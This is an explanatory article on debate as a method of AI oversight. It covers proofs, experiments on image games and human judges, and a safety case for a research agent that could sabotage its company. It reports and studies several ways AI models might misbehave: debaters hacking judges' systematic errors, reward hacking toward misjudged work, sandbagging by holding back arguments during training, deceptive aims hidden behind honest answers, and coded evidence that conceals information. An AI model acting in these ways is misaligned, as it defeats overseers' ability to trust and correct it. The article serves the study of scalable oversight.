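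In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which drops the assumption of unlimited computing power. An honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more. To make this possible, the protocol replaces the step-by-step narrowing with a complete argument, which Alice has to write out in steps that a person could judge. Bob then points to a faulty step. The prime number trick no longer works, because Alice would have to write out a check of every possible factor.

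Without the narrowing, the argument becomes much longer. For a large change to a computer program, Alice would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the general reason, which is that a computation may be short in a form that another AI could judge but far too long to produce in a form that a human could judge. Exploring only part of the long version brings back both the narrowing and obfuscated arguments.

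### Making the proposer find the error

Prover-estimator debate still narrows the dispute to one subclaim each round, but it changes what each side must do. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error, but only if she gets the direction right. In the last round, a human judges a small question directly.

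Suppose Alice splits the prime-number claim into eight ranges, one of which contains a factor, and neither debater knows which. Bob can be certain that the overall claim is false and still give each range a 7/8 chance of containing no factor. Whichever range Alice picks, Bob's estimate is probably off by only 1/8. If she does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1/64. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw that neither side can find, whereas in ordinary debate she would have won with the same flaw.

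Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find suitable estimates with computation not too much greater than Alice's. How much more he needs depends on how many subclaims she splits her claims into each round. With q subclaims per round, the computation includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, which is 64 for two subclaims but almost 17 million for eight.

An honest Alice can win only if she can also answer all the subquestions she raises and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subanswer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. The smaller ρ is, the less a few small errors in the subanswers can affect the conclusion.

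For example, suppose we judge whether a drug works by what most studies found, and two thirds found that it works. Eliminating that majority requires flaws in a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones. If each favorable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, the errors can be correlated so that exactly a quarter of these studies are always wrong. The conclusion is then always wrong too, so ρ = 4. If a conclusion instead requires eight subclaims all to be true, one error is enough to overturn it. If exactly one subclaim, chosen at random, is always false, each has a 1/8 chance of being wrong but the conclusion always fails, so ρ = 8. For a proof with a thousand indispensable steps, ρ = 1,000.

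Without the stability assumption, Bob can deny a true conclusion by slightly lowering many probabilities. An honest Alice cannot show that any one of them is far off, so she is no longer guaranteed to win. Bob's guarantee against a dishonest Alice remains, though it holds only on average over many questions.

The original proof mistakenly defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the others) instead of the separate probability of each subclaim. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 version states the repaired theorem. The theorem also assumes that training leads the models to the best strategies. Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that this did not happen when they trained small models on the protocol.

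Li and colleagues later found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice states her subclaims and her answer to each. If Bob shows that the argument exceeds the permitted ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. After d rounds, the judge checks the remaining subclaim. If Alice's original claim was false, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>.

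With three levels of evidence, a vote among 99 papers at each level, and ρ = 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of catching a false claim, so 300 independent debates would catch it about 99 percent of the time. Checking everything would require 99³, or nearly a million, papers. The guarantee also applies to each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for either debater whatever the other does.

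In this protocol Bob doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers are false. He solves an optimization problem about the form of the argument, which an ordinary program could do for the judge. A clever opponent is hardly necessary, because the protection comes from the ban on unstable arguments, the random choice of what to check, and the judge. But when every subclaim must be true, as with the eight running costs, ρ equals the number of subclaims and the protocol is no better than the 1-in-8 check.

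Li and colleagues proved that this limit is unavoidable as long as the judge is a black box. If the best available argument has a sensitivity of ρ at every level, any protocol needs on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> human judgments to find a flaw reliably. The original game avoids this only because its opponent has enough computing power to find the flaw on its own. An opponent is therefore most useful when a single hidden mistake would invalidate the argument, provided the opponent can find it.

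### When the judge is wrong

As Zhang and colleagues observe, the proofs about debate define the human's answer to the last small question as correct. Suppose instead that the official judges 1,024 cost entries and always misreads one of them, for an average accuracy of 99.9 percent. A dishonest Alice who knows about the error can put her false number in that entry. Bob's honest objections will then lead the debate to it, so she can win every time. Narrowing a debate to a single point therefore also makes the judge's rare errors more dangerous.

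Systematic mistakes are more serious than random ones, which asking again can correct. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the human judge recognizes it as one.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) studied this danger in recursive debate and called it judge hacking. They argued that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. If five judges each err independently 10 percent of the time, a majority of them errs only 0.9 percent of the time. As with layered safeguards, the benefit disappears if all five misread the same entry.

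In their tests, Carro and colleagues got the best results from human juries when they weighted votes by confidence, but they did not let debaters search for a jury's weakest point. That search is the hard case because the members of a jury that improves average accuracy may still share an error that a trained debater can find.

A person judging a debate may be unable to follow a hundred statements at once but able to check any three in a row. Irving and colleagues showed that the PSPACE result still holds for such a judge, much as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking each move against the rules and counting the score at the end. They suspected that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits debate, but whether people are above that threshold is an empirical question.

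### Errors that grow through amplification and reward modeling

Amplification and recursive reward modeling have no opponent to search for mistakes. Both rely on an induction from simple tasks to harder ones, which fails if the human gets the simplest cases wrong or if errors grow from one step to the next.

The idea of stability helps to show how fast errors can grow. Let ε<sub>k</sub> be the share of questions that the model answers wrongly after round k. Combining subanswers multiplies this error by at most ρ. The human's mistakes in combining them, together with imperfect distillation, add new errors δ. In the worst case,

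ε<sub>k+1</sub> = ρε<sub>k</sub> + δ.

Suppose an answer requires four subanswers, all of which must be correct, so that ρ = 4. If the model starts without errors and each round adds 0.1 percent, the error rate after five rounds can reach 0.1 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 34.1 percent. If ρ = 1, it can reach 0.5 percent. Errors can shrink if the human asks several helpers the same question and takes the majority answer, but this requires the helpers to make different mistakes, and copies of one model often make the same ones.

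Human mistakes can also repeat throughout the tree. If the official always forgets maintenance costs when comparing two lines, a model trained to imitate the official will omit them from every comparison, and asking more copies of the model will not help. Guan and Hou suspect that relying on people to choose the subquestions, as amplification does, may not extend to superhuman performance.

In recursive reward modeling, ε<sub>k</sub> can stand for the share of work that the user misjudges with help from agent A<sub>k</sub>. But the new errors are less likely to be accidental here, because reward hacking can teach A<sub>k+1</sub> to produce work that its evaluators misjudge. A model trained by imitation can copy a human error, but its training does not reward it for finding new ones. The induction for recursive reward modeling therefore needs a stronger premise, that the assisted user judges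 correctly even when the work has been optimized for a high score.

### A good reward and a model that adopts the goal

Even a perfectly accurate reward does not determine what a model is trying to do. In his 2020 overview of eleven safety proposals, Evan Hubinger assessed outer and inner alignment separately for each one. A proposal achieves outer alignment if a model that pursued the training objective would behave as people want, and inner alignment if training produces a model that pursues that objective.

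Suppose debate always rewards the more truthful transit report. One model might write truthful reports because its goal is to tell the truth, and another because its goal is to get through training and be put in charge of the transit system. If they write the same reports, they earn the same reward. A better opponent or a wiser judge might expose a false report, but neither can tell these models apart by their truthful ones.

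Hubinger therefore supplemented debate with transparency tools, which are methods for examining a model's internal workings. He added intermittent oversight to one version of amplification, so that a human assisted by the current model regularly inspects that model for signs of deception. The hope is to catch deception before the model becomes good at hiding it. He added relaxed adversarial training to another version of amplification and to recursive reward modeling. In this method, an adversary describes situations in which the model might behave unacceptably, and an overseer estimates from the model's internals how likely it is to do so. The adversary doesn't have to construct the exact situation, which a deceptive model might recognize as a test.

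None of the thirteen parts in the opening comparison provides, on its own, an inspection that reveals something about the model's aims that its answers do not. The schemes can contribute, because an overseer with AI assistance may understand the results of such an inspection better than an unassisted one. Without the inspection, we can only hope that a model trained to act honestly will also have honest aims.

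### Four claims in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The sketch by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate to be honest. The argument has four main claims:

| Claim | Main support | What fails without it |
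|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at the debate game | Training, with evidence that the agent has explored the possible strategies | Theorems about optimal play do not apply, and the agent may be avoiding strategies that training would reinforce |
| Being good at the game means being mostly honest | The debate protocol and accurate human judgments | The agent may win with obfuscated arguments or by exploiting the judge |
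| The agent will not become much less honest in use | Continued training during deployment | Honest behavior before release may not carry over to new tasks |
| The deployment can tolerate some errors | The choice of tasks and limits on the agent's power | A single lie may be enough to cause a disaster |

The opponent, the narrowing and the judge mainly support the second claim. The first claim depends on whether training works, which even flawless rules cannot ensure. An agent could undermine the first and third claims by holding back good arguments during training, a danger Roger raised for both debate and open consultancy.

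The fourth claim is necessary because the second is only that the agent is *mostly* honest. Under the assumptions of the main result on prover-estimator debate, a model that has learned the best strategy answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. With ε = 0.1 percent, it could still get almost 50 questions in 10,000 wrong, and the theorem does not limit which ones. That might be tolerable for routine experiments that other researchers repeat, but not if one of the wrong answers is a false report that a dangerous model is safe to release.

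The newer protocol by Li and colleagues would relax this dependence, because its guarantee covers each question separately and the company can reduce the chance of missing a false claim by repeating the debate as many times as its budget allows. The guarantee holds only for arguments that are stable enough, and only if the judge is right about every small question a debater can lead the debate to.

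## Image games small enough to solve exactly

The proofs assume players who always find the best move. Language models don't always find it, so when a debate between them goes wrong, it is hard to tell whether the rules or the players caused the failure. Some researchers avoid this problem by studying a much simpler game, in which players show a judge small pieces of an image. A computer can search the possible moves thoroughly, and in some versions completely.

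### Six pixels of a digit

Irving and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2018, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For the judge, they trained a small neural network to recognize digits from a few randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke, then froze it so it learned nothing more. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time.

In the debate, both players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in total. They could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. The player whose digit the judge rated more likely won. Irving and colleagues used a search program that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, rather than training the players. The honest player won on 88.9 percent of images, even though a win required beating all nine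 false digits. With four pixels, the judge alone was right 48.2 percent of the time, and the honest player won 85.2 percent of the time.

Much of this gain came from making the liar name a digit in advance. When any wrong verdict counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won 74.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four. These figures are a fairer comparison with random pixels, because in both cases the judge chose among all ten digits.

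The experiment compared debate only with random pixels. It showed that two opposed players select better evidence than chance does, but a single player choosing its own digit might have done just as well. The judge had also been trained only on random pixels, so it could not allow for the players picking pixels to persuade it. Irving and colleagues chose not to train it on debates because that would have required the true answers, which debate is meant to do without.

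According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík then used debate to train an image classifier. The classifier saw whole images and guessed the digit in each. A debate tested each guess, and the classifier learned only from the guesses that won. It became more accurate than the debates that trained it, probably because some of their errors canceled out. But the debaters were weak, and randomly chosen pixels would probably have trained it about as well.

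### A consultant for comparison

In 2026, researchers rebuilt the game to find out what the opponent adds. They divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge see four. That allows 58,905 possible selections, few enough for a computer to try them all. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs of animals and vehicles), each with ten classes. They also made a "whitened" version of each, for six datasets in total. Whitening removed simple statistical differences between the classes, so that a linear classifier could do no better than chance.

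In the consultancy game, Alice names a class and reveals the four cells that make the judge most confident in it. She can name any class, which makes this open consultancy, and she is as persuasive as the search can make her. In the debate game, Alice names a class, and then she and Bob reveal two cells each, either taking one turn each or alternating one cell at a time. Alice tries to raise the judge's confidence in her class and Bob tries to lower it, each allowing for the other's best replies (minimax). Alice sees the whole image, but she isn't told to be honest and names a wrong class whenever she expects it to score higher.

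In these games, proposer accuracy is the share of images on which Alice names the true class. It matters more than judge accuracy because a finished model answers without debating.

### Setting how hard the players optimize

The researchers varied the players' strength with quantilization, a method Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer instead picks at random from the top n percent of a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take.

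If the quantilizer picks from the top fraction q, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is also at most 1/q times as high. Suppose one in a thousand sets of four cells badly misleads the judge. A player who picks from the top tenth will show the judge such a set at most 1 percent of the time, and one who picks from the top hundredth at most 10 percent, while a maximizer might do it every time. The method depends heavily on the trusted distribution, and MIRI notes that it works poorly in repeated games.

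In the image game, the trusted distribution is a random choice of cells, but Alice still names the class with the best average score over the cells she might show. At the weakest setting, this is the class that the judge rates highest on average across all 58,905 sets of cells. On MNIST, that class is correct 93.5 percent of the time, which is far better than guessing, while the judge is right 60.6 percent of the time from one random set.

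### Against a frozen judge

The first experiment used a frozen judge trained on random cells, as in 2018, and searched every possible game on 10,000 test images per dataset. The table gives proposer accuracy in percent. The averaged judge represents Alice at her weakest, and the last two columns show players at full strength.

| Dataset | Averaged judge | Consultancy | Two-turn debate |
|---|---|---|---|
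| MNIST | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.5 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

As the consultant grew stronger, its accuracy fell on every dataset, by 3.1 to 22.8 points. Debate's accuracy stayed nearly flat, ending between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above the averaged judge's. At full strength, debate beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points.

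Without an opponent, Alice needs only one unusual combination of four cells that makes, say, a sandal look like a bag. When Bob replies, she needs two cells that still convince the judge whichever of the 561 possible pairs he chooses, and few misleading choices meet that condition.

But averaging the judge over random cells, with no opponent, gave almost the same protection. Even at the best setting for two equally strong players, debate beat the averaged judge by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six datasets. The judge seemed able to do better with better-chosen cells. When the researchers chose cells to favor the class that a classifier with access to the full image would name, the judge came within 2.3 points of that classifier on every dataset, reaching 96.8 percent on whitened FashionMNIST. That figure may overstate how well the judge can do with honest evidence,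 since it may partly reflect how easily a search through 58,905 sets of cells can steer this judge toward any class.

### Against a judge that learns the game

The theorem about debate and PSPACE guarantees only that a suitable judge exists for each problem, so the researchers also trained judges on the game itself. They alternated between searching for the players' best moves against the current judge and adjusting the judge toward the true class. Searching every game at each step would have taken too long, so every format got the same budget of 1,296 judge evaluations per image. Consultancy used them on 1,296 random sets of cells, two-turn debate on 36 pairs for Alice with 36 replies to each, and four-turn debate on six candidates per turn (6⁴ = 1,296).

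No debate format meaningfully beat consultancy with these judges. On MNIST, when the judge could see Alice's claim, consultancy reached 94.4 percent and the best debate format reached 94.1 percent. On whitened FashionMNIST, one debate format led by 0.8 points. In a separate CIFAR-10 run, debate led by about one point, a lead that the researchers estimated was not statistically significant.

Putting the whitened FashionMNIST results for both kinds of judge together shows how the parts interact (proposer accuracy in percent):

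| | Frozen judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 50.6 | 75.5 |
| Two-turn debate | 73.3 | 75.4 to 76.2 |

Adding an opponent or training the judge raised accuracy by more than 20 points, but doing both was hardly better than training the judge alone, so the two are redundant in this game. The comparison is rough because the trained judge used a different network, saw Alice's claim, and faced a consultant that searched far fewer sets of cells. But the weaker search doesn't seem to explain why accuracy with the consultant improved. In a later run with trained judges on the same dataset, increasing the search from 324 sets to 1,296 raised that accuracy from 73.6 to 76.6 percent.

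Longer debates did worse. Four-turn debate trailed consultancy by 5 to 6 points on MNIST and by 8 to 10 on whitened FashionMNIST. The researchers had no clear explanation. One possible cause is that the players searched only six candidates per turn, since the two debate lengths performed almost equally when the players could search every game against the frozen judge.

The rules for Bob mattered too. If he only attacks, he risks nothing by criticizing, so the researchers tried making him name a class of his own right after Alice. When Alice's class was strong, his best choice was often to name the same one, which made the score zero whatever happened and gave neither player a reason to reveal useful cells. Alice still named the true class 89 to 94 percent of the time on MNIST, but a judge that couldn't see her claim was right only about 58 percent of the time. Letting Bob name his class after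 all the cells were visible largely fixed the problem.

Results were worse in a version where the judge learned to predict only whether Alice's claim was correct. For ten of the thirteen judges, training error decreased steadily while Alice's accuracy fell to about 10 percent, which is chance level. A judge can make this prediction well without making Alice honest, because if she picks classes at random, a judge that always answers "wrong" is right nine times out of ten.

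### Hiding who revealed what

If the contest itself helps the judge, knowing which player revealed each cell should matter. The test used control judges trained on games with the same rules but with the four cells shuffled, so they could not tell who had revealed which cell or when. Bob still played in these games, so the shuffled controls measure the value of knowing who chose the evidence, while consultancy measures the effect of removing Bob.

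Shuffling lowered the judge's accuracy on MNIST when the judge could not see Alice's claim. With Bob as a pure critic, accuracy fell from 92.3 to 87.0 percent in two-turn debate and from 85.2 to 73.7 percent in four-turn debate. But the judge may simply have been using Alice's cells to work out which digit she had named. Shuffling also did not consistently harm Alice's own answers, which were more accurate with shuffling in four of the six debate formats.

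When the judge could see the claim, shuffling changed its accuracy by at most 2.4 points and sometimes raised it. The trained judge had mostly learned to accept Alice's claim and to lower her score when the cells exposed a lie. It relied on little else in the debate's structure.

Accuracy may not measure everything an opponent does. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) studied a similar game in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*. A helper, Merlin, shows part of an image to a classifier, Arthur, who learns during the game. Without an opponent, the two can develop a code. Merlin might show the sea whenever the image contains a boat and the sky whenever it contains an island, although both kinds of image contain both sea and sky. Arthur is then always right, but the evidence wouldn't tell anyone else whether the image contains a boat or an island. An adversary, Morgana,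 can break the code by showing Arthur the sky from a boat picture.

Wäldchen and colleagues tested this on census data by training Arthur to accept only men while penalizing Merlin for revealing a person's sex. When Arthur was not trained to resist Morgana, Merlin signaled sex through education for men and working hours for women. Adding that training made Merlin reveal sex openly again. A larger penalty made him hide it, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45 percent, close to chance. The adversary mattered here even though the judge was learning, because the test measured whether the evidence really supported the decision, which the 2026 comparison between debate and consultancy did not.

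### Does the opponent do what the proofs describe?

The 2026 researchers concluded that Bob acted mainly as a regularizer, keeping Alice's optimization away from extreme choices that exploit the judge. In the proofs, an opponent has a stronger effect, letting a judge settle questions that the judge could not settle with a single advocate. If that had happened here, debate should have clearly beaten both the averaged judge and, once the judge had learned the game, the consultant. It did not clearly beat either, which is consistent with the researchers' conclusion.

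This result doesn't count against the proofs, because recognizing a shirt from four cells may not require an opponent. Debate was also at a disadvantage because Bob chose two of the four cells to hurt Alice's case. The researchers suggested trying three cells for Alice and one for Bob. Their judges were tiny networks, and a more capable judge might make better use of the debate.

The two substitutes for Bob, random cells and a trained judge, may also be missing outside image games. Random cells usually point to the right class, but random lines from the transit report would rarely expose an understated cost. Training the judge requires true answers, which nobody has for the tasks that scalable oversight targets. An opponent could matter more on those tasks than it did here, though this game does not show that debate works where random evidence is useless.

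The players also could not argue. As a minimal substitute, the researchers let them attach a one-bit signal to each cell and tested this on two datasets. The judge used the signals, but Alice mostly used hers to repeat her claim, and accuracy changed by about one point at most. Real arguments can do more because they let a judge benefit from reasoning it could not have done itself. The researchers suspected that arguments help debate most when the judge already has the evidence but lacks the capacity to work through it.

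## Debates before human judges

In experiments with human judges, the debaters argue in words, usually about a story, whereas the players in the image games could only point at evidence. One debater defends the right answer to a question about the story, another defends a wrong answer, and a judge who hasn't read the story chooses between them. The researchers know the right answer, so they can count how often the judge picks it and how that changes when they remove the opponent, the arguments or the quotations.

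### Arguments beside an open book

The questions in the early experiments come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus for every judge they convinced, and the bonus was five times as large when they argued for a wrong answer. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could search the whole story.

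The judges had the story alone, the story and both sides' quotations, or the story, the quotations and the arguments. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers had considered the best decoy. On these questions, the judges were right 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 percent with the quotations, and 71.7 percent with the arguments as well. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

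One possible reason was that neither argument answered the other. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added rebuttals by professional writers and gave 16 selected judges five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 74.8 percent of the time when they saw only the story and quotations, 72.8 percent with arguments, and 72.2 percent after the rebuttals. These differences were not statistically significant. Poor rebuttals do not seem to explain the result, since 90 percent of the rebuttals supporting the right answer in a sample the researchers graded clearly responded to the opposing argument.

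### Hiding the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge could not read the story and saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted, which software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. Nineteen people, most from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges.

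Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as a single debater, and debates ended sooner, after 2.7 rounds on average instead of 4.0, so judges did not have more to read in debates. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed over time.

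Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. Since consultants argued for the wrong answer about half the time, judges must have been right about 88 percent of the time when the consultant was honest. If judges reacted the same way in open consultancy, and consultants there chose the right answer 90 percent of the time, judges would be right 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 60 = 85 percent of the time, about the same as in debate.

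Michael and colleagues also read the mistaken verdicts, about 25 in each format. In 52 percent of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get a decisive piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The most common problem in the mistaken debates, at 46 percent, was that the honest debater had not used the evidence in the story well.

The experiment differed from the earlier ones in three main ways. The judge could not search the story, the debate could always go on for another round, and the judge could ask questions. Michael and colleagues suspect that all three differences helped, but the design cannot separate their effects.

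### Models as debaters

When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, the benefit of having an opponent disappeared. Judges were right after 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, so an opponent had little left to expose. They were right only 74 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer.

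In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that could not see the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. As before, the judges could not see the story, and software verified the quotations. Debates and consultancies both had three rounds and at most 900 words. The researchers chose 21 human judges for the test by how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts, not by how often they were right.

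Human judges were right 60 percent of the time with only the question and the two answers, 78 percent with a consultant, and 88 percent with a debate. People who can read the story answer about 89 percent of such questions correctly, though Khan and colleagues expected somewhat higher accuracy on the clearer questions they selected. Model judges were right 48 percent of the time unaided, 54 percent with a consultant, and 76 percent with a debate.

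Khan and colleagues also removed the judge's questions. Human judges were equally accurate whether they could comment after each round or only read the finished transcript. Of the three changes that might explain the success of Michael and colleagues, letting the judge ask questions therefore looks the least important.

### Quotations or contest?

An opponent adds both criticism and quotations that the other side has reason to leave out. The quotations seem to account for much of the benefit.

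A judge's accuracy depends on which passages the judge sees, not how many. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, consultants quoted more text per round than the two debaters combined. By the end they had revealed 5.8 percent of the story, compared with 3.5 percent in debates, but judges still did worse with consultants. If Alice is lying about the story, she can quote at length and leave out the one line that refutes her, whereas in a debate Bob has every reason to quote it.

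Khan and colleagues tested quotations and arguments separately, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. In both debate and consultancy, the judge did best with quotations alone, worse with quotations and arguments, and worst with arguments alone. The arguments helped the side defending the wrong answer. Model judges did best in debates of one or two rounds. Debaters write simultaneously in the first round, so neither has answered the other. These results fit the early experiments, in which people benefited from quotations but not from arguments or rebuttals.

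Human judges may benefit more from the back-and-forth of debate than model judges do. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the wrongly judged debates they examined, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could expose a lie. They also suggested that a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent cannot refute it, even without a supporting quotation. If so, the opponent's failure to refute a claim gives the judge evidence that quotations alone cannot provide.

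In a direct test, human judges who can't read the story would see both sides' quotations, with and without arguments. Parrish and colleagues set up this comparison in the pilot for their two-turn experiment, but used the pilot to select judges and set time limits. Until someone measures the difference, the experiments with stories support the combination of an opponent and evidence that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues expected debate to fail without such evidence, because the dishonest debater could invent a different story.

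### Judges who start with the wrong belief

The city official in the transit example might well have an opinion about which design is better, whereas hardly any judge has one about an obscure science fiction story. Carro and colleagues therefore asked people what they believed before and after a debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. It had no hidden text to quote from, and the participants were not allowed to look anything up.

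In one debate, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The debater defending it cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The opposing debater, who had to argue as though no reliable supersonic aircraft existed, replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A reader who has never heard of Concorde has no quotation that would show which debater is right.

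The five experiments had 507 participants, including 92 in the main debate test and 80 in consultancy. Carro and colleagues first asked each participant about the general topic and tried to balance the groups so that about half of each would start with the wrong general belief. They achieved this for debate (45 of 92) but not quite for consultancy (32 of 80). Accuracy on the specific statements rose significantly with debate, from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, and fell with consultancy, from 51.25 to 48.75 percent.

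The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. It ended only nine points above, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. With two statements to choose from, guessing at random would be right half the time.

The changes of mind are more informative. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| | Right at first | Changed to wrong | Wrong at first | Changed to right |
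|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 38 | 4 (11%) | 54 | 19 (35%) |
| Consultancy | 41 | 18 (44%) | 39 | 16 (41%) |

Consultants corrected people about as often as debates did, but they misled people about as often as they corrected them. Few people who read a debate gave up a right answer. If half of each group had started with the right answer, these rates would have produced about 62 percent accuracy after debate and 49 percent after consultancy, so the different starting points do not explain the advantage of debate. But the opponent's presence may not explain all of that advantage, because participants in consultancy questioned the model themselves, while those in the debate group only read a transcript.

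*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes a similar weakness in people who face a single persuasive model with no opponent. When they had little confidence in their own answer, and so most needed help, the model was as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only to people who were already confident of the truth. Arguing for the truth also helped models less than it helped human persuaders.

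In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, consultancy also raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 points out of 100, while accuracy fell slightly. After debates, confidence was a better guide to accuracy, but not a very good one. Judgments with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74 percent of the time. Khan and colleagues used the same threshold for debates with verified quotations and found that such judgments were right 94 percent of the time. The tasks and judges were too different to attribute this gap to the quotations alone.

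Carro and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which people have weak opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which many people have strong opinions. Debaters and consultants could refer to evidence, but the judges could not look at the sources. Carro and colleagues report that debate also did better than consultancy there, though human judges gained less than in their own experiment, where judges had started from a lower level. The 2025 study also covered 184 claims about climate change, but only with model judges, so its evidence about human judges comes only from the COVID-19 claims.

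### Juries and model judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had separately read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. When they weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, the groups were right 45.8 percent of the time before the debate and 65.3 percent after it.

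Most of this gain came from the debate itself. In a largely overlapping sample, individual readers were right 61.3 percent of the time after the debate, so combining their votes added between one and four points. In another experiment, 127 participants read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for up to ten minutes. The discussion did not make them more accurate (63.0 percent before, 62.2 percent after), but their average confidence rose by five points.

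Model judges gained less from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but three other commercial models showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent after debate and from 84.4 to 76.6 percent after consultancy, though only the second drop was statistically significant. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The models had probably learned many of these facts in training, so the debates gave them little new information and could still lead them to abandon a right answer.

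Small models had the more basic problem of judging mostly by the order of the speeches, which no opponent can correct. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, an open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent after debate. The model was right 67.7 percent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, but only 27.3 percent when it came second.

Carro and colleagues tested juries of models that were instructed to hold right or wrong beliefs about the topic. Expanding the jury from three models to seven did not significantly improve its accuracy under any voting or discussion rule. In juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. When the copies could disagree, those in the minority changed their answer three times as often as those in the majority, regardless of who was right. However, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to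 64.3 percent in juries of seven that mixed different models and personas. Because these juries varied both at once, the experiment cannot show which kind of diversity mattered.

### Debaters with little practice against their judges

None of these experiments trained debaters for long against the same judges, so none could show whether judge hacking would develop. The debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment came closest. They argued before the same small group of people for months, learned the result of every debate, and competed on a leaderboard. But they were human and took part in a limited number of debates, and Michael and colleagues acknowledged that the group may have failed to discover strong dishonest strategies.

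Khan and colleagues applied some optimization pressure by selecting the most persuasive of several arguments. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is encouraging for debate, but the model that selected the arguments did not learn from the human judges' verdicts. The debaters also often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the most plausible wrong answers, but they left open whether debate would work with models that deceive on purpose.

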